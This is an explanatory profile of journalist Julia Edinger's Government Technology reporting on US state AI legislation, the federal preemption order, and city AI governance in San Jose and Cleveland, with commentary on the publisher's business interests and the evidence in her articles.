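# Julia Edinger's reporting on US state and local AI policy

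## Who Julia Edinger is and what kind of journalism she does

Julia Edinger is a senior staff writer at Government Technology, a US trade publication for the people who run technology in state and local government. She covers state laws about artificial intelligence, federal attempts to limit those laws, and how cities and states govern and use AI themselves. Her articles are news reports on votes, orders, appointments and programs, often based on interviews with the officials in charge.

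Edinger has a bachelor's degree in English from the University of Toledo and then worked in publishing and media, according to the author's note under Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*, her April 2026 article about a network of public agencies that share AI policies and templates. She had joined the magazine by October 2021. The staff list in Government Technology's *GT Mag Oct2021* (2021) is the earliest dated record of her there, so she may have started sooner. She was still a staff writer in April 2025, since a copy of Government Technology's *About Us* from that month lists only Skip Descant and Thad Rueter as senior staff writers. By November 2025 the magazine's publisher, e.Republic, listed her as the third. She was therefore probably promoted between those two months, though the website may have been updated late. An older profile, Government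 Technology's *Julia Edinger*, still lists her as a staff writer.

### Regulating AI companies and governing a government's own AI

States and cities matter to US AI policy for two separate reasons, and Edinger's coverage is much easier to follow if readers distinguish them.

State legislators make rules for private companies, and they wrote their own AI laws during the years when Congress passed no general one. Colorado's 2024 law put duties on companies that build AI systems or use them in important decisions about people, such as hiring. A law like this can apply to a company that does business in the state even if the state government buys nothing from it, and somebody, usually the attorney general, can sue a company that ignores it.

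State and local governments also buy and use AI themselves. The program of Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025*, a conference held in November 2025, shows a range of uses. San Francisco had launched Microsoft's Copilot Chat to 30,000 staff. San Jose was testing software that spots illegal dumping and graffiti on its streets and reports them to 311, the city's service for non-emergency requests. The Texas Secretary of State's office was using Anthropic's Claude, together with an Amazon tool, to black out personal details in public records. Governments manage their use of AI through governors' executive orders to state agencies, purchasing rules, policies on what staff may type into chatbots, training courses, and public inventories of the systems in use. A chief information officer (CIO), the official who runs a government's technology, is often in charge.

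Confusing the two leads to mistakes, because news that a state has "adopted an AI policy" can mean either that AI companies with customers there have new legal duties or that state employees may no longer paste residents' records into ChatGPT. The politics also differ. President Trump's December 2025 executive order targeted state laws on AI companies, not cities' rules for their own staff.

It is more useful to sort AI rules by who has to obey them than by whether they are laws or policies. San Francisco, for example, is building its AI inventory under a city ordinance, which is a law that binds the city itself. Purchasing is harder to classify because it affects both governments and companies. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet is a form that describes a vendor's system so that agencies can compare products before they buy. A city that asks for one is managing its own purchases, but a vendor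 that wants the contract has to disclose some information about its system. A company with no interest in government contracts can ignore the form, but it could not ignore a statute.

### The publication and its readers

Government Technology is written for the people who do this buying and governing. It describes its readers as managers, elected officials, CIOs and technology staff at all levels of government. Its publisher, e.Republic, lists readers' job titles ranging from chief technology officer to procurement executive and network or data center administrator. By its own count, the company has more than 4.5 million unique visitors a year and about 93,000 newsletter subscribers, though visitors are not necessarily officials.

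The readership affects what counts as a story. *CITO Elizabeth Crowe Gets Cleveland 'Braced for the Future'* (Edinger, 2026) is about the city's chief innovation and technology officer, who wants Cleveland to keep changing its processes as technology advances and thinks residents now want to deal with government "differently." A general newspaper would more likely report on what a new system cost, whether it worked for the person who needed a permit, and who objected to it. An outlet on AI safety would probably not cover Cleveland's city hall at all, because it covers the most capable models and the companies that build them, including what the models can do, whether people could misuse them or lose control of them, and how good the tests are.

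A trade reporter focuses more on the practical question of what another government did and whether the reader's own could do the same. Trade reporters cover council votes and new job titles that national papers skip, and they know how procurement works. The drawback is that their readers, sources and subjects are the same group of people. An official who talks to Government Technology is talking to peers, often about their own project, and has good reason to describe it favorably. The residents affected by the project are not the audience, and trade coverage tends to give them less room.

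### What e.Republic sells

Government Technology is a division of e.Republic, a California company founded in 1984 that also owns the magazine Governing and a market-news service, Industry Insider. e.Republic's *Fueling Transformation for State and Local Government and Education* lists the company's other lines of business besides news: more than 100 events in 48 states, councils of officials, surveys and awards, market intelligence, and marketing services for private firms. Advertisers can also buy sponsored content and what e.Republic's *A Proven Path to Public-Sector Growth* calls "custom thought leadership," meaning articles and papers that present a client as an expert.

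The customers for much of this are firms that sell technology to governments. e.Republic's *Who We Are* (2025) puts annual spending in that market at $3.5 trillion. The pitch to vendors in e.Republic's *Get Ahead of the Curve* is that officials form their preferences long before a formal procurement begins, and that e.Republic can put vendors in front of them before then, partly through its news brands. e.Republic says more than 900 companies rely on it. It showcases Microsoft, which used Government Technology's media and newsletters to reach hundreds of thousands of government decision-makers as agencies were exploring AI.

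Readers' trust is part of what e.Republic sells to advertisers. Its catalog of custom content (e.Republic, 2024) quotes a marketing manager at a Fortune 500 company who likes working with the firm because its audience already trusts it. Reporters such as Edinger earn some of that trust. Government Technology also tells advertisers its themes in advance through its *2026 Editorial Calendar*, which invites them to align their "solutions" with the needs of state and local government. Magazines do this routinely, and a theme determines little about an individual story.

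In December 2022 Leeds Equity Partners, a New York private equity firm, invested in e.Republic. Government Technology's *e.Republic Joins Forces With Leeds Equity Partners*, the company's announcement, describes the investment as significant. JEGI CLARITY (2022), which advised e.Republic, called the deal a sale and described the company as a "market acceleration platform enabling technology sales into state and local government." To the magazine's readers, e.Republic calls itself "a catalyst for better government." The two descriptions are compatible if better technology makes for better government, which is more or less what the company believes. But the publisher earns money when governments and vendors connect, which matters to a reader with doubts about a particular technology.

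e.Republic also grades and rewards the officials whom its reporters cover. Its Digital States Survey, as NASCIO's *e.Republic* explains in the member directory of the state CIOs' association, grades all 50 states on how well they use technology to solve problems. Its Center for Public Sector AI gave one of its first "AI 50" awards in 2025 to Leila Doty, the analyst who led the writing of San Jose's AI policy. At the GovAI Coalition's summit that year, city CIOs shared the program with people from Amazon Web Services, Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, and one session dealt entirely with the consulting firm Deloitte's use of Anthropic's models in government. The contact for companies that wanted to sponsor the 2026 edition was Heather Earney, whom Government Technology lists as its director of sales operations.

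A company whose AI product appears in an article may also advertise with the publisher, and the official who praises the product may have won a prize from the publisher or spoken at its conference. These possible ties are a reason to read the coverage carefully, but no evidence has surfaced that a sponsor shaped anything Edinger wrote.

As a safeguard, e.Republic labeled paid material according to how much control the sponsor had, under a disclosure policy that survives in a 2017 archive copy. Sponsors paid for "special reports" and might contribute to them, but did not review them before publication. They did review sponsored papers, videos and webinars, and they produced "contributed solutions" entirely themselves. The labels may have changed since, though Government Technology still lists sponsored articles under a separate heading in its menu. Editorial and business roles were less separate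 at the top, where Dustin Haisler was both editor-in-chief and president in April 2025. Edinger's San Jose article about the coalition also discloses, in a footnote, that Government Technology hosts the coalition's summit in partnership with the coalition and the city.

### Whose opinion is in a news report

Edinger does not seem to have publicly stated her own view of AI. Web and news searches found no interview, podcast, panel or opinion piece in which she gives one. She did not speak or moderate at the 2025 summit, although e.Republic's chief executive and vice president of content strategy both moderated sessions there.

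Her choice of subjects doesn't show what she thinks of AI laws either. A reporter who writes ten articles about state AI laws may admire the laws, think they are a disaster, or just be covering what an editor assigned. Her beat is also a standard one among outlets that cover state and local government. Kaitlyn Levinson of Route Fifty, a competing outlet, has covered both an expert's case for a "sweet spot" in AI regulation and how Missouri's AI director trains state employees, according to Route Fifty's *Author Archive*.

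An article can safely be attributed to Edinger only if a byline, the page's author data or another reliable page names her, since other people wrote several of Government Technology's pieces on AI policy. The Cleveland piece names her both under the headline and in the author data. Authorship is less clear for others, because some copies of the magazine's articles circulate without a byline and some items are published under a collective name, which has its own profile page, Government Technology's *Editorial Staff*. Government Technology's *Julia Gilban-Cohen* profiles a colleague who shares Edinger's first name and writes for the company's Center for Digital Education.

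In her San Jose article, Edinger quotes Stephen Caines, the city's chief innovation officer, as saying that AI could make public services "faster, safer and more cost-effective." That is Caines's opinion, however often she quotes it. She also paraphrases Khaled Tawfik, San Jose's CIO, as saying that the coalition's status as a city initiative limits its ability to grow and raise money. That is likewise Tawfik's view, and he was then asking the city council to change that status.

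Near the end, Edinger writes, "The coalition has delivered value to San Jose government as well." It matters that she makes this claim herself rather than attributing it to a source, and that the only people she quotes or paraphrases are San Jose officials (Caines, Tawfik and the mayor, Matt Mahan). A reader who wants to know whether the coalition's work has improved the city's AI projects will need other sources.

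That finding comes from one article, however, and is weak evidence of Edinger's convictions. A reporter writing a short item on a unanimous vote has no obvious reason to look for a dissenter. The sentence about value might be Edinger's considered judgment, the result of an editor's cut, or a compressed version of something an official told her. A pattern across many articles would be better evidence, though it could still reflect the publication's habits more than hers.

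Readers learn more about a reporter from her fact checks. If she points out that an official's claim contradicts the text of a law, they can tell that she checked the claim, but not whether she supports the law.

Headlines deserve the least weight, because editors write or rewrite them in most newsrooms, and Government Technology employs a news editor and copy editors. The Cleveland article's headline puts "Braced for the Future" in quotation marks, which suggests the phrase is Crowe's rather than a verdict on Cleveland, and someone other than Edinger may have chosen it.

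## State AI laws and federal attempts to limit them

Edinger has a byline on one article directly about this subject, *The Impacts of a Fragmented AI Legislative Landscape*, which Government Technology published in early 2025 as state legislatures were opening their sessions. In it, she asked what happens when every state writes its own rules. The magazine published two fuller reports later that year. *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* is about a survey of state laws, and *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation* is about President Trump's December 2025 order. The available copies of both lack a byline, and no other reliable page names a writer, so it is unclear whether Edinger wrote either.

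Her main source for the signed article was Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. He argued that a state policy on public-sector AI makes expectations clear to agencies and their vendors, and that vendors already know how to handle different rules in different states. Edinger also cited two people who worried about fragmentation. Aaron Poynton, board chair of the American Society for AI, said companies may leave a state whose policies they dislike. Tara Wisniewski of ISC2, a cybersecurity association, wanted regulators to harmonize their rules because small businesses lack the specialist teams that help large corporations comply.

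Anex-Ries and Poynton were partly talking about different things, so both could be right. Anex-Ries meant rules for a government's own AI, which vendors treat much like any other contract terms. Poynton was also worried about laws that bind a company whether or not it sells to the state.

### What the states have passed, and why the counts differ

The survey in the November 2025 report came from the Council of State Governments (CSG), an association of state governments. CSG counted 252 AI-related measures proposed by states and territories in 2025 and found that only 12 states had not yet enacted any AI legislation.

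Government Technology's examples of state AI legislation vary widely in what they do and whom they bind. Texas Senate Bill 1964 sets transparency rules for government use of AI, while another Texas law requires companies to get explicit consent before using biometric data commercially. Utah's 2024 AI act contains what CSG considers the first consumer protections written specifically for AI. A California law prohibits malicious AI-generated media in election communications, and North Dakota requires a disclaimer on political media that uses AI to impersonate someone. The list also includes a Louisiana resolution on AI training for education staff, a Michigan bill to protect whistleblowers and a North Carolina bill against algorithmic rent increases. It is unclear from the article whether the last two passed.

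State AI laws are hard to count. If 12 states had no AI law in November 2025, then 38 had at least one. A month later Governing, Government Technology's sister magazine, reported that 46 states had passed 159 AI laws in 2025 alone. The two figures can't both be right under one definition, and the cut-off date probably doesn't explain the eight-state gap, since most legislatures finish their work by summer. The two counts more likely use different definitions of an AI law. A broad definition would include a privacy statute with one clause on automated decisions, funding for a university's AI center, or a resolution setting up a study committee, while a strict one might exclude all three.

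Counts of bills differ even more. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, was tracking over 1,000 AI-related bills from 2025, about four times CSG's total. The National Law Review (2026) counted about 250 bills on government use of AI alone, almost as many as CSG counted for all AI bills. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that just over 100 of the 2025 bills became law, or roughly one in ten.

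MultiState noted that people who want Congress to override the states often cite the thousand bills. But companies only have to comply with bills that become law, and only some of those laws apply to private business. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) counted just four states with broad rules for the private sector: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas.

CSG also scored states on AI competitiveness, using seven indicators:

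- AI legislation that supports development
- how many companies on Forbes' list of the top 50 in AI are based there
- venture capital for startups
- how many data centers it has
- how much electricity it generates in a year
- cloud computing capacity
- the share of jobs that require AI skills

Government Technology pointed out that AI legislation raises a state's score. This would be a weak answer to people who think state laws drive AI companies away, because CSG decided in advance to count legislation as an advantage, so the score cannot show that it is one. The article also shifts from legislation "to support development" to the total number of AI measures. A tax break for data centers clearly supports development, but a duty to check hiring software for bias may not. CSG also has a stake in the argument, since it joined a letter criticizing Trump's order, according to Route Fifty's *AI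 preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026).

### The moratorium

Republicans in Congress first tried to restrain the states with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation, which they put into the 2025 budget bill. The House passed the bill 215-214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

In June, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states wrote to oppose the moratorium. They warned that it would "wipe out" laws on consumer transparency, patient protection and government purchases of new technology, according to PolitiFact. A May poll by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Echelon Insights found that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the moratorium. Common Sense Media's founder later defended state laws when Trump signed his order, so the group is not neutral.

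It was unclear how much the ban would have affected governments' own use of AI. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* predicted that it would not block laws that guide state agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' warning about purchasing. NASCIO, the state CIOs' association, said in a May statement that states would be less able to serve residents and protect their data if they could not enforce their own AI standards. If MultiState read the bill correctly, some of these concerns were misplaced.

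The Senate struck the ban 99-1 on July 1, 2025, after Senator Ted Cruz of Texas failed to win support for a version that let states keep regulating child protection and online privacy, according to DC Journal. House Republicans later considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill but backed off. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) describes the Senate vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium but sees lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI in Washington.

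### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so he could not repeal Colorado's law with one. He could tell agencies to sue states, withhold money and prepare federal rules. In the order he signed on December 11, 2025, he gave federal officials the following jobs, as Government Technology reported:

1. Set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. Its possible grounds include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations.
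2. Publish a list, within 90 days, of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Officials were to look especially for laws that make AI models "alter truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures the Constitution may not allow.
3. Write new conditions, also within 90 days, for the remaining money in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal fund for extending internet access. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose the part known as non-deployment funds.
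4. Start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
5. Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
6. Draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, meaning that it would displace them.

Only a new federal law could override state AI laws on a large scale. The other measures could still hurt a state, and the broadband condition had the clearest financial cost. It applied to non-deployment money, which is what a state has left after paying for its broadband projects. *Showdown* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, explains that more was left over because the administration had told states in the summer of 2025 to put cost-efficiency above everything else when choosing projects. States had planned to spend the remainder on programs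 such as digital literacy and telehealth. Cooley put Colorado's share at $405.9 million, and Lawfare cited an estimate of $21 billion for the whole country.

Trump also sought to put conditions on other federal grants. A state with a law the administration disliked could still get discretionary grants if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period, according to Roll Call (2026).

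The exemptions in the proposed federal law may have been the most useful news for officials who run government technology. The law would leave alone "lawful" state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, and on state governments' own procurement and use of AI. A CIO writing rules for chatbots in state offices therefore had little reason to worry about that bill. But as Government Technology describes the order, the exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, not to the task force or the funding condition. David Sacks, who led Trump's AI policy, said the administration would challenge only "the most onerous" state laws and would not oppose child safety measures, but that assurance wasn't binding. A state CIO could also lose broadband money because of a law on private companies that the CIO had no part in writing.

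### The arguments over preemption

Trump argued that companies could not invest if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states." That overstates the best-known state laws, which impose duties such as disclosure and incident reporting. The more serious argument is that developers usually offer the same AI model everywhere. If states set different requirements, a developer must track all of them and will often build to the strictest. One large state can then in effect set the rules for residents of other states, who never voted for its legislators.

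New York and California both regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, but their requirements differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two laws. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. New York defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers also answer to a different agency in each state. Large companies can manage two overlapping sets of rules, but two could become twenty, which would be harder for startups because they have fewer lawyers.

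Opponents can reply that much of this burden is manageable. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when a life is in immediate danger, would mostly meet both deadlines. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry, told PolitiFact that designing AI with safety in mind builds trust and helps adoption in the long run.

Their better argument is that no national standard exists yet. If Congress blocks state laws before passing its own protections, there will be a period, perhaps a long one, when nobody regulates what those laws covered. Doug Robinson, NASCIO's executive director, suggested a compromise in Route Fifty in which the federal government would set minimum protections and states could add to them. That would protect residents everywhere, but it would not give companies a single set of rules.

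Much of the dispute is therefore about what Congress would pass. People who expect a strong federal law soon can reasonably give up state laws in exchange. But Congress has gone years without passing a general AI law, so it is also reasonable to want federal protections in place before giving up state laws.

### How Government Technology covered the order

Government Technology's report on the order includes very little of the supporters' case. It mentions that Trump wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws, then immediately adds that, according to some, state AI laws clarify the rules for businesses that want to work with government. Anex-Ries had made much the same argument in Edinger's article months earlier. That argument doesn't address Trump's complaint, which was about laws on private companies. His proposed federal law would leave some state rules alone, including those for government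 vendors.

The section of the article headed "Industry reactions" contains no technology company or trade group. The writer quotes or cites these people and organizations:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat
- the American Civil Liberties Union
- Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI
- Common Sense Media
- Public Citizen, a consumer group, for a report on the industry's political spending
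- CDT

All of them criticized the order or the industry. The opposition crossed party lines, since it included DeSantis, a Republican, though his comment seems to date from three days before Trump signed the order.

Supporters of Trump's AI preemption order were easy to find. Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025) also raised many doubts about the order, but it quoted the trade group Business Software Alliance and an executive at the AI company Dataminr. The executive said that a patchwork of state rules makes it hard to innovate and to solve problems for governments. Government Technology's readers work for those governments and might have wanted to know whether he was right.

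The article's most sweeping statement is in the writer's own voice: "Experts say the EO, the latest such attempt, is illegal." Legal experts thought the order was unlikely to succeed in court, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), and Lawfare argued that Congress had not clearly allowed officials to tie BEAD money to a state's AI policy. But the order also asks advisers to draft a bill and tells the Justice Department to look for cases to bring, which a president can lawfully do. A more accurate sentence would have said that many experts expected courts to reject the funding condition and the broader claims to override state law.

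The writer is also inconsistent about what the order could do. The writer begins by saying it would "effectively limit" states' ability to enact AI laws, and later notes that Trump did not specify how long the limits would last. In between, Lieu and DeSantis explain that an executive order cannot preempt state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) attacked major outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked state laws. Government Technology's headline, which used "Reining in," was more careful, but the article's opening has some of the same problem.

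Edinger's best fact-check concerns Colorado, the only state Trump named in his order. He cited its law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of rules that force AI models to alter truthful outputs. Edinger points out that no provision of the law requires this, a useful correction that readers could not have learned from the order. It does not fully refute Trump's argument, because a company with a legal duty to prevent discrimination might adjust its model anyway. Whether the adjusted model would be less truthful depends on how accurate it was before.

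None of this is good evidence about Edinger, since she may not have written the article. In the piece she signed, she gave Anex-Ries the most space but let two people with the opposite worry explain their view. The December report may be less balanced because of the deadline, or because most groups that quickly issued statements were angry.

### Since the order

States continued to legislate on AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators across the country, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

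The administration had more success with private pressure on Republican states. Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on the most advanced AI models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. A Missouri bill on AI liability ran into trouble because the state could lose $900 million in broadband money. A funding threat can evidently influence legislators before any agency carries it out, even if a court might later find it unlawful.

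Official enforcement was slower. The Justice Department had set up its task force by early February 2026 but had not publicly acted against any state law, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In-House Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation*, an anonymously run legal tracker, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block Colorado's law, which was due to take effect on June 30, and that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. This appears to conflict with the Associated Press report, which found no sign in mid-June that the White House had carried out its threats to go to court against a state's AI law or withhold money. Perhaps the Associated Press did not count joining a company's lawsuit as going to court, or perhaps one of the accounts is wrong.

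The White House sent Congress its outline for a federal AI law on March 20, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that technology companies and investors praised it, while lawmakers in states with strong AI laws objected. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to oppose any preemption. Their letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), complained that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption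 would need bipartisan support.

Congress had still not settled the question by late November 2026, when a bipartisan council of governors proposed a federal framework for national risks that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. On December 1, almost a year after Trump signed his order, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, announced its annual survey of state AI legislation under a headline saying that state regulation had expanded (Jones, 2026).

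## How cities and states govern and use AI

At least four of Edinger's signed articles cover how governments run their own AI. Two are about San Jose, California, one is an interview with Cleveland's technology chief, and one is about whether cities and counties need a chief AI officer. San Jose is the best documented because the city later published results for a project Edinger had described while it was still being tested.

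### San Jose's AI policy

San Jose released guidelines on generative AI in August 2023. It founded the GovAI Coalition that November, and in March 2024 the coalition released a toolkit to help other local governments write AI policies. Edinger reported in the 2024 Government Technology article *AI Group, New Guidelines to Chart a Path Forward for San Jose* that the city manager had just approved a broader AI policy for the city. City officials had developed it with other coalition members and aligned it with the coalition's template.

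The policy covers what the city should look for when it buys AI products and how it should reduce the risks. "It's really defining how we deal with AI," Khaled Tawfik, the city's CIO, told Edinger. But she doesn't report any specific requirements. She doesn't say whether the city must turn away a vendor that won't explain how it tested its system, who decides that a project is too risky, or what happens if a department ignores the rules. This may be because the policy was still in its early stages, as she describes it. A CIO elsewhere who wanted to copy it would have had to use the toolkit instead.

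Tawfik argued that members should share the work because AI moves too fast for one city to keep up alone. If they divide it, no city has to employ every kind of specialist. He also said that San Jose's AI work was helping the city recruit, which is hard because it competes with Silicon Valley companies for staff.

### The GovAI Coalition becomes a nonprofit

The coalition began with a video call that about 50 agencies attended. More than 200 agencies had joined by the time of Edinger's 2024 article. She reported in Government Technology that by April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members at over 900 agencies in several countries.

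Those numbers are good evidence that officials want help with AI. They don't show how many agencies adopted a policy, whether employees follow it, or whether it prevented any harm. The average is little more than three people per agency, so a large county might count as a member because a few of its staff signed up. In September 2026, the UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* reported that many local governments still had no policy or guidelines on how employees may use AI at work.

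The coalition planned to collect better evidence. Tawfik told Edinger in 2024 that in the next phase, member cities would put policies and pilots into practice, monitor the effects and report back. Edinger's 2026 article contains nothing from that monitoring, although two years had passed and the city council was deciding the coalition's future.

The council voted unanimously on April 7, 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The main reason was money. Tawfik said a nonprofit would have new opportunities, such as philanthropic funding. The Packard Foundation is paying for the transition, so it adds no cost to the city's general fund. Until the nonprofit has tax-exempt status, the coalition will operate under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that handles money on a project's behalf.

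Government officials will still make up the board, but no city will have reserved seats, not even San Jose, whose CIO chairs the current board. Stephen Caines, the city's chief innovation officer, nevertheless told Edinger that San Jose would "continue to lead and shape" the coalition, which it will have to do by persuading other members.

Tawfik expected the conversion to take about nine months, which would mean finishing in early January 2027. It was probably still unfinished at the start of December 2026.

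Edinger doesn't say who will pay for the coalition after the transition. This matters because the coalition writes the AI FactSheet for vendors and lets people from private companies take part. If vendors became major donors, they would help fund the group that sets the questions they have to answer. There is no sign of this so far, but the new board will need a rule about vendor donations.

Edinger's publication also has a stake in the coalition because it co-hosts the summit. She discloses the partnership in her 2026 article but not in her 2024 one, when it may not have existed yet.

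### The road-camera pilot

In the 2024 article, Edinger also described a test of AI on San Jose's streets. The city drove a vehicle with cameras around and used AI tools from four vendors to detect potholes, vehicles and illegally dumped objects. Officials wanted to know how accurate each vendor's detection was and how each vendor handled sensitive data. Tawfik hoped the city could eventually repair cracks before they became potholes and send crews to the places where people dump trash most often. He said the city would publish a report after three more drives.

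The pilot ran from December 2023 to July 2024, mostly in one of the city's districts, and the city announced results in September 2025. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a fuller account. City staff checked the AI's detections against the footage instead of relying on the vendors' statistics. This makes the figures more credible than marketing claims, although the city was still evaluating its own project.

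| What the AI looked for | Result | Did the city's press release give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% true positive rate | Yes |
| Trash and debris | 88% accuracy | Yes |
| Recreational vehicles | 70% accuracy | No |
| Vehicles that people live in | 12.5% accuracy | No |
| Vehicles parked for more than 72 hours | Unreliable | No |

The parking test failed because the AI couldn't keep track of a vehicle that had moved slightly.

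City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) puts the pilot's best result in its headline. It lists parking violations and lived-in vehicles among the things the AI was trained to spot, but gives no results for either. "Accuracy" is also an imprecise word for the pothole figure, which is a true positive rate. That is normally the share of real potholes that a system finds, and it ignores false alarms. A system that found every pothole but also flagged hundreds of shadows would score 100%, though road crews would soon stop trusting it.

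Mayor Matt Mahan said the pilot had "proven" that the city could identify and fix problems before residents had to deal with them, but the published figures only cover identifying problems.

The low score for lived-in vehicles matters more than its place at the bottom of the list suggests. A missed pothole may lead to a damaged tire, but a wrong report about a vehicle could lead the city to take enforcement action against someone who has nowhere else to sleep. Edinger listed "vehicles" as a target without mentioning that some might be homes, and she quoted no critic of the cameras. Nover's *Can AI fix your city?* reported that the camera cars had caused some controversy.

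San Jose dropped two other targets, graffiti and homeless encampments, because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. The US Department of Transportation notes concerns that the AI misidentified encampments during trash detection, so it could still report homeless people's belongings as garbage even though encampments are no longer a target.

The city said the system automatically blurs faces, addresses and license plates. Neither the city's press release nor the federal summary compares the four vendors, although comparing them was part of the reason for testing four.

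The city used $260,000 from the Toyota Mobility Foundation for a second phase, which extended testing to bike lanes and sidewalks and put cameras on vehicles such as street sweepers. The city said the AI flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents reported them and found 50% more non-pothole hazards than residents did, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*.

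These results are closer to what Tawfik had promised, because they compare the cameras with the existing system, in which the city waits for someone to call 311. They don't show that the city repairs anything sooner. If it has the same number of crews, a longer list of hazards may just mean a longer backlog. The city had yet to measure whether residents file fewer reports, which Caines told StateScoop would be good to see once the cameras are fully integrated into its system.

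San Jose also uses AI to give buses more green lights, and the city said bus speeds rose by 20%. This result is more convincing because it measures the service passengers get, though it is also the city's own figure.

### Cleveland

Cleveland is testing street cameras too. Its chief innovation and technology officer, Elizabeth Crowe, told Edinger in June 2026 that the city was exploring three kinds of AI:

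- assistants for office work, such as Microsoft Copilot or Claude
- tools that collect data for one purpose, including a pilot with the company City Detect, whose cameras look for possible violations of city codes
- AI agents that the city trains itself

Crowe expects some of the agents to be "bread and butter" for city staff within a couple of years, but the published interview doesn't include an example of one.

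The code enforcement pilot deserved more questions. San Jose's results show that the same kind of technology can find some things very well and others hardly at all, so a reader would want to know City Detect's error rate in Cleveland. Detecting a code violation also has different consequences from detecting a pothole, because the violation is somebody's fault and the owner may have to pay for it. Edinger doesn't report how often the cameras are wrong, whether an inspector checks each case before the city contacts an owner, or how an owner can object.

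City employees have asked whether AI will replace their jobs. Crowe answered that it will change jobs, as computers and cars did, and that people would be alarmed if the police still used a horse and buggy. The comparison supports adopting new tools, but it doesn't settle the employees' question, because cars did eliminate work for people who drove and looked after horses. Edinger doesn't include an answer from an employee or a union. Her article is a profile of a new official, which is a forgiving format, and is mostly about cybersecurity, data and software rather than AI.

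The headline of an earlier Edinger article, *Cleveland's Director of Urban AI Steps in as Interim CITO*, could mislead anyone collecting her AI coverage, because "Urban AI" is the city's short name for its Office of Urban Analytics and Innovation. Crowe ran that office and has a background in data analytics, but she wasn't Cleveland's head of artificial intelligence.

### Who is in charge of AI

A chief AI officer is the official responsible for a government's AI policy and use. Edinger wrote about the position in *Do Local Governments Need to Appoint a Chief AI Officer?* (Government Technology, February 2025). Digital Government Hub's *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance* (2025) cites her article when defining the job.

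Edinger found that local governments assigned responsibility for AI in different ways. Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, had just appointed a chief AI officer, and Gilbert, Arizona, had promoted its assistant chief technology officer to a similar post in 2023. In Tempe, Arizona, the chief data and analytics officer had led the writing of the city's AI policy. Long Beach, California, was relying on a part-time, temporary fellow.

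Her main source was Christopher Jordan of the National League of Cities, which represents city governments. He argued that every city needs someone to lead on AI, whatever their title, to prepare the organization, close the gap between what its leaders want and what it can do, and signal that AI is a priority. Smaller cities can add the work to an existing technology job, which is sensible advice for a town that can't afford another executive. But Jordan based his argument on what cities had told the League, and Edinger doesn't compare cities with and without an AI lead. She also doesn't report what the new officers can spend or whether they can stop another department's project.

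Cities have continued to appoint AI leaders, including Seattle and Louisville in late 2025. The National League of Cities' *As AI Spreads Through City Hall, Chief AI Officers Emerge* (2026) describes them as two of the first US cities with executive-level AI leaders. This seems to conflict with Gilbert's 2023 appointment, unless the League defines "executive level" more narrowly. Seattle's officer, Lisa Qian, works within the city's information technology department.

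NASCIO surveyed AI officers in 33 states and territories, and StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported the results in November. At least 46 states have someone in charge of AI, and 25 have an official with AI in their title. In 2023, fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or similar official.

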